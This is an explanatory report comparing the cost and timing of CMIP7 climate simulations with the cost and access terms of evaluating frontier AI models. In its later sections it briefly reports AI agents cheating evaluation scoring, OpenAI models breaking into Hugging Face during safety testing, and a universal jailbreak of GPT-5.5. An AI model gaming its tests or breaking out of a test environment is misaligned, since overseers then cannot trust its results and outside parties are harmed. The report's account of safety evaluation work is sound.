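Some datasets also depend on others. The ozone data come from simulations that need volcanic aerosols as an input. In spring 2025, modellers reported missing values in the volcanic data for the period after the Pinatubo eruption, and participants at a workshop questioned the data for the 1963 eruption of Agung. Correcting the volcanic data meant restarting the ozone simulations, and CMIP expected this to delay the ozone and nitrogen datasets by about two weeks.

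Groups whose models calculate atmospheric chemistry had all the inputs for the control and historical runs by March 2025. Models without their own chemistry also need ozone as an input, so the groups running them had to wait until October for the full set.

The list of inputs has grown along with the models. RealClimate's *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026), a post on a climate scientists' blog, says that the scenarios of the 1980s covered only long-lived greenhouse gases, the solar cycle and occasional volcanic eruptions. Modellers now also need data on short-lived pollutants, land use, nitrogen and, for some models, meltwater from ice sheets. The data producers have the huge job of making all this consistent before the modelling centres can start.

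In CMIP6, early delays left centres less time to run the scenarios and researchers less time to publish papers on them before the IPCC's authors had to finish. In the open review of Durack and colleagues' history of CMIP, Annalisa Cherchi recalled delays in assessing the projections because few papers based on CMIP6 output were ready. In the 2022 survey, 45% of respondents were dissatisfied with the timing of the forcing data.

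### CMIP7's remedies and the centres' reservations

Most experiments no longer have to meet the common deadline. Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) reported in a guest post for the website Carbon Brief that CMIP was working with 40 MIPs, which investigate their questions at their own pace. If a dataset is late, a community MIP can start later.

CMIP also has a permanent project office, hosted by the European Space Agency, which tells centres when datasets are due, passes on corrections and asks when they expect to finish. From November 2024, centres could test preliminary versions of the inputs and report problems in a public forum. The producers of the land-use, ozone and nitrogen data couldn't prepare all the scenarios at once, so CMIP arranged for them to start with the highest-emission scenario and the very low one.

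The organisers also want to update the inputs more often. Dingley and colleagues wrote that CMIP plans to extend the historical data from 2021 to 2025. According to CMIP, Vaishali Naik, who co-leads its work on forcings, has called for annual releases instead of one every five to seven years. A centre that missed one release would then wait only a year for the next.

In the second consultation on the Fast Track, in March 2024, the CMIP International Project Office asked 28 centres about the plans for the forcing data, and ten had comments or concerns. They worried about both delays and overly frequent updates. The comments included requests for a frozen set of inputs, so that results would be comparable and one run of each experiment would be enough. Another request was to keep the 1850 data unchanged between the provisional and final versions, so that centres could do their spin-up and control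 runs early.

Annual releases are compatible with frozen inputs if each release only adds recent years. Extending a historical run from 2021 to 2025 takes four simulated years, or about a day with the coarse HadGEM3. Repeating the run from 1850 takes 172 simulated years, or about seven weeks with the same model, including time in the queue. Annual updates could therefore require little computing, but only if the producers leave the data for earlier years unchanged. A centre would still have to convert, check and publish the extra years each time.

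It's hard to promise that the data for earlier years won't change. In January 2025 CMIP told centres that the volcanic data for the control run should be "very stable from now on", but the correction that spring changed them.

### How far the timetable slipped

These dates come from CMIP's updates to modelling groups:

| Item | Planned | Ready |
|---|---|---|
| Historical forcings, full set | Early 2025 | October 2025 |
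| All forcings for the high and very low scenarios | January 2026 | April 2026 |
| Archive open for CMIP7 output | End of 2025 | June 2026 |

Even the full set of historical forcings contained an error. In February 2026 CMIP announced that the ozone data for the historical period didn't join up properly with the data for the control run. The corrected version contained about 10% more ozone. CMIP recommended that centres using ozone as an input repeat their control, historical and other affected core runs if possible. Four days later, it told them to use the older data for the control run after all.

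Other corrections caused less trouble. When the nitrogen data changed in March, centres that had already finished their runs didn't have to repeat them. The emissions files for the two priority scenarios listed all emissions from burning vegetation as zero. The producers replaced these files in April, and centres that had used the zero values had to start again.

The ozone correction could make centres with slow models miss their target date. In November 2025, around 14 centres told CMIP that they meant to provide the control run, the historical run and the first two scenarios by 1 July 2026. Suppose a centre began repeating its historical run on 12 February, the day of the announcement, and then ran both scenarios at the same time. By a rough calculation, it would finish in early May if its model ran as fast as the coarse HadGEM3 did in CMIP6, and in late August if its model ran as slowly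 as the finer version.

If the centre with the slower model hadn't had to repeat its historical run, it could have started the scenarios in mid-April and finished by mid-June. In this example, the ozone error, rather than the late scenario data, makes the centre miss the July date. The calculation leaves out the time needed for conversion and publication, so the real margin would be smaller.

In the 2024 consultation, one centre warned that groups might not be able to provide simulations by mid-2026 if scenario inputs came early that year.

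The scenario design was also still changing in autumn 2025. After a public review, the designers renamed two scenarios and added a seventh. They published the final description, *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (2026), on 7 April, a week before CMIP announced that the inputs for the first two scenarios were complete.

Researchers who depend on the scenario runs had even less time. ISIMIP, a project that compares models of climate impacts, wanted the data by May or June at the latest. In April its coordinators asked centres for early access to any finished control and historical runs, so they could at least prepare their methods. They wrote that they had "not yet given up the hope" of contributing to the IPCC's next report.

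### What the centres had delivered by late 2026

Dingley and colleagues expected more than 30 centres to contribute over 5 petabytes of data. CMIP expected the first datasets by summer 2026 and recommended broader publication by the end of that year.

It is unclear how many models have published DECK or Fast Track output, because neither CMIP nor the projects using the data have announced a count. On 1 September, *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) described modelling groups as "just getting started" on the full simulations. By mid-November there were some results to discuss. EERIE, a European project on models detailed enough to show ocean eddies, describes in *All things CMIP7* (2026) an online seminar on output that centres had submitted to the archive or were about to submit. One of the models at the seminar was from the Met Office.

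Some centres will probably publish their core runs and the first two scenarios by the end of 2026, but the Fast Track as a whole is unlikely to be complete by then. In 2024, before the delays, 27 of 28 centres planned to contribute on that timetable. By early June, CMIP had reported complete inputs for only two of the seven scenarios. Centres also need time to publish their output, and one warned in 2024 that this made the deadline more ambitious.

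Because of the schedule, the group running the German model ICON-XPP planned to do as much as possible in 2026, using computing time originally scheduled for 2027, according to a report to DKRZ, the German Climate Computing Centre. The group still thought it might not finish some ensemble members of the scenarios that year, or even of the historical runs.

The group also had to freeze its code before a new land model was fully mature, which it blamed on the condensed schedule. It decided to go ahead with two versions of the model. Centres had already complained before CMIP6 that CMIP's timetable distorted how they developed their models. An anonymous referee of Durack and colleagues' history wrote that teams with limited resources may have little time to improve a model between phases and may avoid risky changes.

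The deadline is less certain than it was in CMIP6. CLIVAR, an international research programme on climate variability, gives 15 March 2027 as the IPCC's deadline and plans a three-day workshop in January to encourage papers before then. If a centre publishes its output on the last day of 2026, researchers will have 74 days to analyse it and write it up.

But governments haven't agreed when the IPCC will publish its reports. The Swiss news report *Weltklimarat kann weiterarbeiten*, from cash.ch, says countries including Saudi Arabia, Russia, India and China have tried to delay them. The IPCC's next session is in March 2027. CMIP says there can be no definitive timeline for the Fast Track until the IPCC approves the timeline for its report on climate science. Dingley and colleagues call this a "moving deadline". The uncertainty probably doesn't relieve the centres much, because they have to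 work towards the earliest likely date in case governments keep to it.

### A lighter design and the work in practice

The CMIP7 design is lighter than CMIP6's in some respects. The expected 5 PB of output is about a quarter of the figure usually given for CMIP6. Even if the CMIP6 figure includes copies, the organisers seem to expect less output. The Fast Track also lets centres choose single experiments, and community MIPs can run later.

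Publishing the output, however, involves several new or stricter steps. A centre has to:

- register its institution through new forms;
- register each grid on which it publishes data;
- register its model and the model's components, and wait for a reviewer to approve them;
- repack its files in a prescribed way;
- pass a set of compulsory checks on the files;
- update the software on its data site.

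In the first consultation, four hours seemed a reasonable time for describing a model. CMIP now advises centres to start about a month before they prepare data for publication, and it has asked them for volunteers to review one another's descriptions. Several people at a centre often need to contribute, so CMIP sent out a spreadsheet for them to complete together, but staff then have to re-enter the information in the official forms.

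A centre has to do many of these tasks only once for each model or grid. The checks should also prevent errors that users would otherwise have to repair. The extra work may well be worthwhile, but it comes at the same time as the delayed simulations, and the same people may have to do both.

The centres have said little publicly about the burden since production began. In November 2025, CMIP surveyed them on when they expected to deliver, which doesn't show how many hours the work takes. So far, the evidence shows only that a centre can take part in CMIP7 with less work than in CMIP6. Its actual workload depends on how many experiments it chooses and how many it has to repeat.

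### The case for a separate service

Stevens proposes moving the routine projections out of research and into a separate operational infrastructure. He thinks CMIP has become quasi-operational, meaning that it supplies a product to users much as a weather service does, but with people and computers meant for research. After the move, CMIP would no longer be tied to the IPCC's schedule and could return to scientific questions.

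The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's summary of his article gives an estimate of $3 billion for the size of this activity, but not the calculation or the years it covers. The figures that centres reported for CMIP6 suggest that the $3 billion includes much more than running the experiments. Five groups used 817 million core-hours, which would cost about €16 million at €0.02 per core-hour. Five groups also reported about 77 years of staff time. If all 49 institutions had spent as much on average, and a year of staff time cost €100,000, computing and staff time together would have cost about €235 million.

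That is roughly a tenth of $3 billion. The estimate could be several times too low, since older computers cost more to use and the figures leave out data preparation and storage. Even so, much of the $3 billion probably covers other things, such as building the models or earlier phases of CMIP. Centres would still have to pay for much of that even if a separate service took over the projections.

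Stevens also doubts that the extra effort has produced much new science. In the open review of Durack and colleagues' history, he wrote that researchers had learned most of what they could from CMIP by the time of CMIP3, and that CMIP5 had mainly confirmed it. He argued that some of the biggest advances, such as those on climate sensitivity, came when researchers disregarded model output. He saw little evidence that the models had improved beyond what finer grids and tuning to the standard tests would explain. He also doubted that users were well served, since climate services in Africa still relied on regional projections made from CMIP5.

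Other reviewers disagreed, at least in part. Ben Santer, who studies the causes of climate change, said CMIP had given critical support to the IPCC's finding that human influence on the climate is unequivocal. He added that large ensembles in CMIP5 and CMIP6 had made it much easier to separate the effects of human activity from natural variability. These ensembles came after CMIP3, so they count against Stevens's claim that little has been learned since.

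But Santer also thought that Durack and colleagues relied too much on downloads and citations. He asked for specific scientific successes to support the case that CMIP's value outweighs the "opportunity cost" of taking part. Cherchi asked what CMIP6's massive effort had gained over earlier phases. Neither the critics nor the defenders have compared the benefits of a larger CMIP with what the same people could have done instead, and it's hard to see how anyone could measure that.

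The case for a service doesn't depend on settling this argument. Stevens called updating the scenarios "a necessary and valuable activity" but questioned whether CMIP was the right way to do it. In 2023, Jakob, Gettelman and Pitman had argued for making climate modelling operational. Some centres have similar concerns. In the 2024 consultation, one asked the panel to define the Fast Track clearly as an operational part of CMIP. It wanted to limit that work so that it could develop the next version of its model.

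### Annual updates and five-yearly scenarios

Dunne and colleagues replied that no centre yet has the capacity to take on such a service. Hewitt and colleagues propose a gradual change instead. Modelling centres would extend the historical simulations every year and run new scenarios every five years, timed to match the Global Stocktake, in which countries review their progress under the Paris Agreement. The MIPs would continue as research. CMIP would first test annual updates of the forcing data, then explore regular projections, and eventually hand the routine work to a partly operational activity outside its research mandate.

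The historical run and the scenarios are the most downloaded CMIP data, so a service that produced only these would meet much of the demand. But the historical run and six scenarios take only 646 of the 7,291 simulated years in the core and the Fast Track, or about 9%. With the control run, which a service would also need for each new model, the share is 14%. Moving these runs to a service would therefore relieve centres of deadlines more than of computing.

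A service could save more by keeping the same model for longer. Hewitt and colleagues note that centres wouldn't have to update their models for every set of projections. With an unchanged model and unchanged 1850 inputs, a centre could skip the spin-up and most of the DECK, and it would already have working conversions for its output. Research centres may not want to do this. Of 27 centres, 24 planned in 2024 to use a newer model than in CMIP6, and the other three planned to use only CMIP6-generation models.

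Hewitt and colleagues say that delivering the service regularly would also need sustained funding, and that CMIP still has to work out how to govern it. If the same centres did the work with the same staff and no extra money, they would have a yearly obligation on top of their research, and the burden could grow.

The plans are at an early stage. A sustained operational mode was among the topics at a CMIP workshop in Kyoto in March (DKRZ, 2026). Germany already divides some of the work between research and service institutions. The national weather service hosts the website of the German CMIP7 project, CAP7, which covers the DECK and future scenarios. DKRZ, a computing centre, helps to prepare the output for publication, so the modellers can leave part of that work to it, but they still have to run the simulations.

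## What evaluations cost a frontier AI developer

A climate modelling centre runs CMIP's experiments itself and pays for them, whereas a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) can leave much of the testing to outsiders. They can test a model over the internet, often at their own expense, so the developer's burden depends on who runs the test and what help they need.

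The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, describes evaluations as "structured tests of model capabilities in a given domain". Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of scoring them. In the simplest benchmarks, the model answers questions. In others, it works as an agent, using tools such as a web browser and taking many steps to finish a task. Software called a scaffold gives the model its tools and returns the result of each step.

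The burden has several parts, which fall on different people:

| Part of the burden | What it includes | Who mainly bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Running the model on the tasks | Whoever runs the test |
| Staff time | Setting up the test, drawing out the model's full ability, checking results | The tester, with help from the developer's staff |
| Calendar time | Days or weeks before release | The developer if it waits, the tester if it doesn't |
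| Access | Special versions of the model, technical information | The developer |
| Security and legal risk | Leaked secrets, misuse, damage during a test | The developer and anyone harmed |

### What the computing costs

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues published some of the most detailed figures on the cost of evaluating agents in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). They ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each.

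The costs behind that average vary widely between models. Developers charge by the token, a short piece of text. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 and $0.40. These are customer prices, and a developer presumably pays less to test its own model.

Cost also depends on the benchmark and the scaffold. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists costs of $7.80 to $2,829 for one run of GAIA, a benchmark that combines web search with reasoning. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $9,500. Spending more doesn't guarantee a better result. On one web-browsing benchmark, an agent scored 40% for $1,577, while another with a different model and scaffold scored 42% for $171.

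Typical costs are lower than these extremes. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median of roughly $800 for testing one agent once on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks. But one attempt per task is a poor measure of reliability. On a customer service benchmark, an agent's score could fall from 60% in a single run to 25% when it had to succeed in all eight runs. Running the whole leaderboard eight times would have raised its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

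Testing the best models is also getting more expensive, even though a given level of ability is getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined token counts from three benchmarks with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running whichever model held the record rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

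Both trends are possible because the newest models are larger and reason at greater length. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computing, setting the record costs ten times as much. The exact rate is uncertain, since the dataset includes only five to seven record-holding models per benchmark. On a software benchmark, the average cost across all models stayed about the same, although some runs cost thousands of dollars.

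These figures count each benchmark as a single run. The actual bills were often higher because Epoch AI, the research organisation that supplied the token counts, ran many of the benchmarks 8 to 16 times.

### Small budgets can hide what a model can do

A tester can save money by limiting how many tokens an agent may use, but the agent may then fail tasks it could have completed. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, measured this effect by varying the limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents in its cybersecurity tests solved around 8% of the tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens. Some tasks took up to 50 million.

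AISI estimated the length of cybersecurity task that one recent model could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate rose from around 40 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens to around four hours with a limit of 50 million. A regulator who saw only the lower figure would seriously underestimate the model.

Extra computing doesn't always improve results. Kapoor and colleagues found that a higher reasoning setting reduced accuracy in most of their comparisons, and AISI saw no further gains from going beyond the usual limits on a healthcare benchmark. AISI suggests that agents benefit most where they can check their own work, for example by running code. Such abilities also matter for cyberattacks, so testers can't easily use less computing when measuring them.

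The number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in line with the time a person would need. AISI estimates that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. At Claude Opus 4.1's input price, 50 million tokens would cost $750 and a billion would cost $15,000. But agents reread much of the same text, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that these repeated tokens cost about a tenth of the normal price. The cost could therefore be nearer $75 for 50 million tokens and $1,500 for a billion, plus a surcharge for output.

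### Short questions and long tasks compared

The computing cost of an evaluation follows from a simple formula:

- cost = tasks × repetitions × cost per attempt

Suppose a benchmark has 200 short questions, and each takes 1,000 tokens of input and 5,000 of output, including the model's reasoning. At Claude Opus 4.1's prices, the input for each question costs $0.015 and the output $0.375, so one attempt at a question costs $0.39.

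Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the spending and time limits for a benchmark of long tasks. The benchmark consists of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. An agent has to prove or disprove each statement in a form that a computer can check. Each attempt can use up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time.

| | Short questions | Erdős problems |
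|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 200 | 68 |
| Cost per attempt | $0.39 | up to $300 |
| Cost with one attempt per task | $78 | $20,400 |
| Cost with eight attempts per task | $624 | $163,200 |

The long tasks cost about 260 times as much, although there are only a third as many of them.

Epoch AI's actual costs fit the formula. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems in a benchmark run that cost roughly $20,000. Four other models solved none. Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets, and it solved three more problems. In total, the attempts with this model cost over $220,000.

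The successful attempts cost only $4,000 to $5,000 in total, based on the prices Epoch AI lists for each solution. About 98% of the money went on failed attempts. An agent that finds a solution can stop early, but one that is stuck continues until it reaches the limit. Tests near the edge of a model's ability are therefore especially expensive, and they are often the ones that matter most for safety.

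Even the $163,200 cost of eight attempts at each Erdős problem is small for a frontier developer. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million and calls evaluation "a rounding error" by comparison. The eight attempts would cost 0.3% of a $50 million training budget, and ten evaluations of that size would cost about 3%.

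If each attempt at a week-long task took a billion tokens and cost between $1,500 and $15,000, eight attempts at each of 68 tasks would cost between $0.8 million and $8.2 million. The upper figure is 16% of a $50 million training budget. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) also expected thorough and timely testing of new abilities to cost perhaps millions of dollars a year.

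Universities and small testing groups run out of money much sooner than a frontier developer does. Running PaperBench three times on each of six models, as a research team might do for a paper, costs more than $150,000. A computing bill that the developer would hardly notice can be the main obstacle for these groups.

### The work before and after a test

Before Kapoor and colleagues built their shared software, setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week, so nine benchmarks would take nine weeks. If a software engineer costs $200,000 a year, those nine weeks cost about $35,000, nearly as much as the computing for all nine models.

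Some evaluation work is wasted. Kapoor and colleagues paid for runs and then had to discard the results because they found that one scaffold had leaked test data to the agent. Developers also changed how outside software connects to their models, which broke several scaffolds. Centres in CMIP6 had a similar problem when the data standards changed while they were converting their output.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the work in more detail. METR, a non-profit, estimates how long a software task can take a human before an AI agent is likely to fail at it. Its staff first arrange access to the model and try it on a small set of tasks. They choose a scaffold and fix problems that would make the model look weaker than it is. Evaluators call this work elicitation.

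METR then starts about 1,000 runs, six for each task. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. The runs could in theory finish in about a day, but equipment fails, tasks need repairs, and several people check runs in which the agent may have cheated the scoring system. METR has limited capacity and sometimes skips a model. In May 2026, it had no published estimate for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3.

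Long tasks also require a lot of human work before any model attempts them. METR pays skilled professionals to do its tasks to measure how long they take. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the other 26. Having three people attempt each of those 26 would take at least 624 hours of work, and some might give up before finishing. The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* notes that METR gives little weight to its data on how reliably people succeed, because participants had too little incentive to complete the long tasks.

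Test designers have to repeat this work as models improve. CMIP has used much the same core experiments for several phases, and a run with four times the carbon dioxide remains informative however good the climate model is. But an AI benchmark loses most of its value once the best models can solve nearly everything in it. In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number of long tasks. By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report*, the new set was almost too easy for the strongest models.

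Publishing solutions can also make a test less useful, because they may end up in a later model's training data. By late October 2026, Epoch AI (2026) had reported solutions by people or AI systems to 17 of the 68 Erdős problems. Epoch AI can leave out solved problems when it tests later models, but that leaves fewer problems to test them on.

Replacing a benchmark with a harder one can be expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes a request to the testing company EquiStamp for a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to exploit unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive said he would have to compete with governments to buy information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before any model took the test. One developer dismissed the problem and suggested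 its model could find new flaws on the open internet.

The people who design and run the tests do most of this work. The developer's staff do it for internal evaluations, and they also have to support outside evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, expect developers to need staff who can set up secure access and oversee the testing. Developers may not have enough people with that experience, and those they have may be busy with the release.

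### Weeks before release

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks. They often share a single connection to the model that limits how much they can use it, so extra money for computing wouldn't let them run many more tests.

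A week is barely enough for an evaluation like METR's, even if nothing goes wrong. Charnock and colleagues write that testers with less than three weeks usually can't design new methods or repeat tests that failed, so they rely on existing tests and may find only the obvious dangers. A short evaluation spares the developer a delay, but its results are less reliable.

The cost of a delay is harder to estimate than the cost of computing. Suppose a developer spends $50 million training a model that will be its best for six months. If testing postpones the release by four weeks, the developer loses about 15% of that period, equivalent to $7.7 million of the training cost. That is nearly 50 times the $163,200 cost of eight attempts at each Erdős problem.

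This calculation probably overstates the loss in some cases, because outsiders can test a model while the developer completes its own checks. It may understate the loss if customers move to a competitor in the meantime. But the calculation suggests that a developer with money to spare could have good reason to refuse a long evaluation. The developer may also change the model during those four weeks and release a version that outsiders haven't tested.

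### Access and the risk of leaks

Testers can examine a model in more or less depth. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- Black-box access: testers send the model requests and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning.
- Grey-box access: they also see some internal information, such as the probability the model gives each possible next token, and may train it further on their own data.
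- White-box access: they can inspect and change the model's internal calculations.

Deeper access makes testers less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but it also exposes more of the developer's secrets. For instance, a tester may be able to work out details of the model's size and design from its token probabilities. Someone who tests models for several companies could also accidentally pass know-how between them.

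Even black-box testers may need a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, because refusals can hide the model's capabilities. A dishonest tester could use that version to prepare a cyberattack.

Charnock and colleagues think leaks are unlikely and that developers could make them even less likely with safeguards from other industries, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and supervised rooms for reading documents. This is plausible, but they rely mostly on experience elsewhere and don't show how many hours such safeguards would take at an AI developer. Technical methods that let outsiders test a model without seeing its secrets are still too slow and cumbersome for reliable use on a large scale.

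An evaluation can also harm people not involved in it. In 2026, faulty test set-ups let agents reach real systems. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during safety testing. A developer that wants to test dangerous abilities therefore has to pay for stronger isolation and closer monitoring as well as the test itself. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that such measures help but may not contain a system much more intelligent than their designers.

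There is no public estimate of what safer test environments cost, and developers don't publish the staff hours they spend on outside evaluations, so we can't rank all the parts of the burden. The available figures suggest that computing is a minor expense for a developer unless the tests consist of very long tasks. Staff, time before release and secure access are more likely to limit how much testing a developer accepts.

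### Do testers ask for the same thing twice?

In CMIP6, more than 20 MIPs sent requests to the same modelling centres. Frontier AI developers also deal with several testers at once. AISI and Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, both evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, and Axios reports that testers share connections to unreleased models. This shows only that their work overlaps in time, and they may be testing different things.

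*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that evaluations are often duplicated. It describes a developer paying to run a set of benchmarks, an academic group repeating part of the work, an auditor paying for a third run and a journalist for a fourth. This is plausible, because most testers publish only a final score, so others don't have the detailed results to reuse. But the article doesn't count how often this happens.

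One of its apparent examples is also misleading, because the article describes a total of $46,000 for 242 runs as an independent reproduction of the agent leaderboard. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* reports that the leaderboard's own runs had cost $46,000 by the time the data was collected, including runs added after the original paper. That study reused the results without paying for them again.

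The leaderboard paper reports that other researchers had already tested some of the same models on the same benchmarks, but many of its combinations of model and benchmark were new. Only two of the nine benchmarks had earlier results for four or more of the models with the same scaffold, and many of the earlier results weren't comparable.

Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says that without common technical standards, assessors design their tests differently, which makes their results hard to compare. CMIP6's organisers could merge overlapping data requests because the MIPs used common definitions. But if two AI testers want to measure the same danger in different ways, a developer can't satisfy both with one result.

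Some repetition is worthwhile. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an outsider who repeats a developer's test may find mistakes in it or show that small changes in wording alter the result. Repeating every test takes a lot of time and computing, so assessors more often repeat only those with results that are surprising or close to a safety threshold.

Repeated tests of a public model cost the developer little, since the testers pay for the tokens. Before release, each additional tester may need an account, an agreement and help from the same few employees. There appears to be no public count of the requests to test before release that a developer receives from government institutes, regulators, customers and researchers, or of how many overlap.

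## How much outside evaluation AI developers have accepted

CMIP's organisers asked climate centres how many simulated years they would accept. Nobody appears to have published a similar survey of frontier AI developers, so the best evidence of how much outside evaluation they would accept is what they have already let outsiders do.

A questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, comes closest. The institute asked developers whether outsiders had tested their model for dangerous abilities before release, and on what terms. Three developers' answers are available. Elon Musk's company xAI had commissioned no outside tests. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI and OpenAI, which answered for its o3 model, gave these terms:

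| | Zhipu AI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Longest continuous access | More than three weeks | More than two weeks |
| Deepest access | Safety filters switched off | No filters and no training to refuse harmful requests |
| Limits on use | None | Higher than for customers, but capped |
| Publication | Varied, sometimes without the company's approval | Findings from before release needed approval |

The form offered several lengths of time to choose from, so the answers also set upper limits. OpenAI's longest test lasted between two and three weeks, and Zhipu AI's between three and five. Zhipu AI may have been describing a plan rather than a completed test, because it wrote that it intended to share its model with testers it preferred not to name.

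These answers show what developers did, which may differ from what they would tolerate. OpenAI might have accepted four weeks if a tester had asked, or the testers may have needed only two. Developers like to announce agreements, but the requests they refuse seldom become public. Since the summer of 2026, they have also been under heavy political pressure to allow outside evaluation. A developer would therefore tolerate at least as much as it has accepted, given the pressure at the time. Restrictions that a developer repeatedly imposes on different testers are better evidence of what it objects to.

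### Government tests before release

Government institutes have asked for relatively little access to models, for a limited time and usually shortly before release. In 2023 several leading developers pledged to give the British institute, AISI, such access. By June 2024 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done so, according to *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024). OpenAI had shared models after launch, but it was unclear whether it had shared any before.

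That spring, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called testing before release a nice idea but "very difficult to implement". By August he was looking forward to a test of Anthropic's next model. Anthropic and OpenAI had just agreed to give the American AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to new models before and after release, according to SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* stresses that the company's agreements with both institutes are voluntary.

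From May 2025, AISI tried every week to break OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, using tools that the public didn't have, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic wrote that the work of CAISI and AISI had "materially improved the security of our systems". Developers have reason to be polite about government partners, but the claim is plausible, because testers can find flaws in the safeguards that the developer would otherwise discover only after release.

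Outside evaluators still depend on developers to grant access voluntarily. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites the institutes' work as an example of deeper access, but reports that outsiders often get only black-box access. Google DeepMind frequently mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors, which makes it hard to find out how much time or access they had.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 shows how little a government test can bind a developer. AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards that works for many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final safeguards blocked all verified serious cases. But AISI couldn't properly test the final version, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out. OpenAI may not have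 refused a second test, but it was willing to release the model without one.

### METR and Apollo Research

METR and Apollo Research long worked under similar conditions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that until recently outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, the saved version of the model about to be released. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that most outside evaluators had no access to the developer's live internal systems.

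Apollo Research argues that such tests come too late. A developer's staff and agents may use a model for months before release, and a test of the final version can't show whether the developer monitors that use properly. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 happened well before any final checkpoint existed.

After that attack, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigate on its premises. They had two days at first, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The three published their findings, but they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong,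 overconfident or missing key details.

More days on site would probably have made that report more reliable. It isn't known whether the investigators asked for more and OpenAI refused, or everyone wanted a quick answer.

### Tests by a competitor

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. This required little access, since the models were already public, but each company had to trust a direct competitor. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. Anthropic ran its in-house tests on OpenAI's models with some of the external safeguards switched off, looking for behaviour such as flattering the user, helping with misuse and undermining oversight.

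The two companies published their separate findings in parallel in August. The exercise did not delay any release or expose any unreleased product. It shows that neither company objects to a rival publishing unflattering results about its models, at least when the rival is taking the same risk. It is little evidence of how either would react if the other asked to test an unreleased model.

### The pledge to embed evaluators

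In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same on 12 September. An employee can watch a model being trained, talk to colleagues and see how the company makes decisions, so both men were offering far more access than any earlier tester had received.

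Later that month, executives of six companies, including Google and Meta, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The promises did not specify who would pay the evaluators, what they would see or whom they would report to, as CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) noted in October.

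Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and said it would pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money, and it acknowledged that the standards for access, reporting and funding weren't settled.

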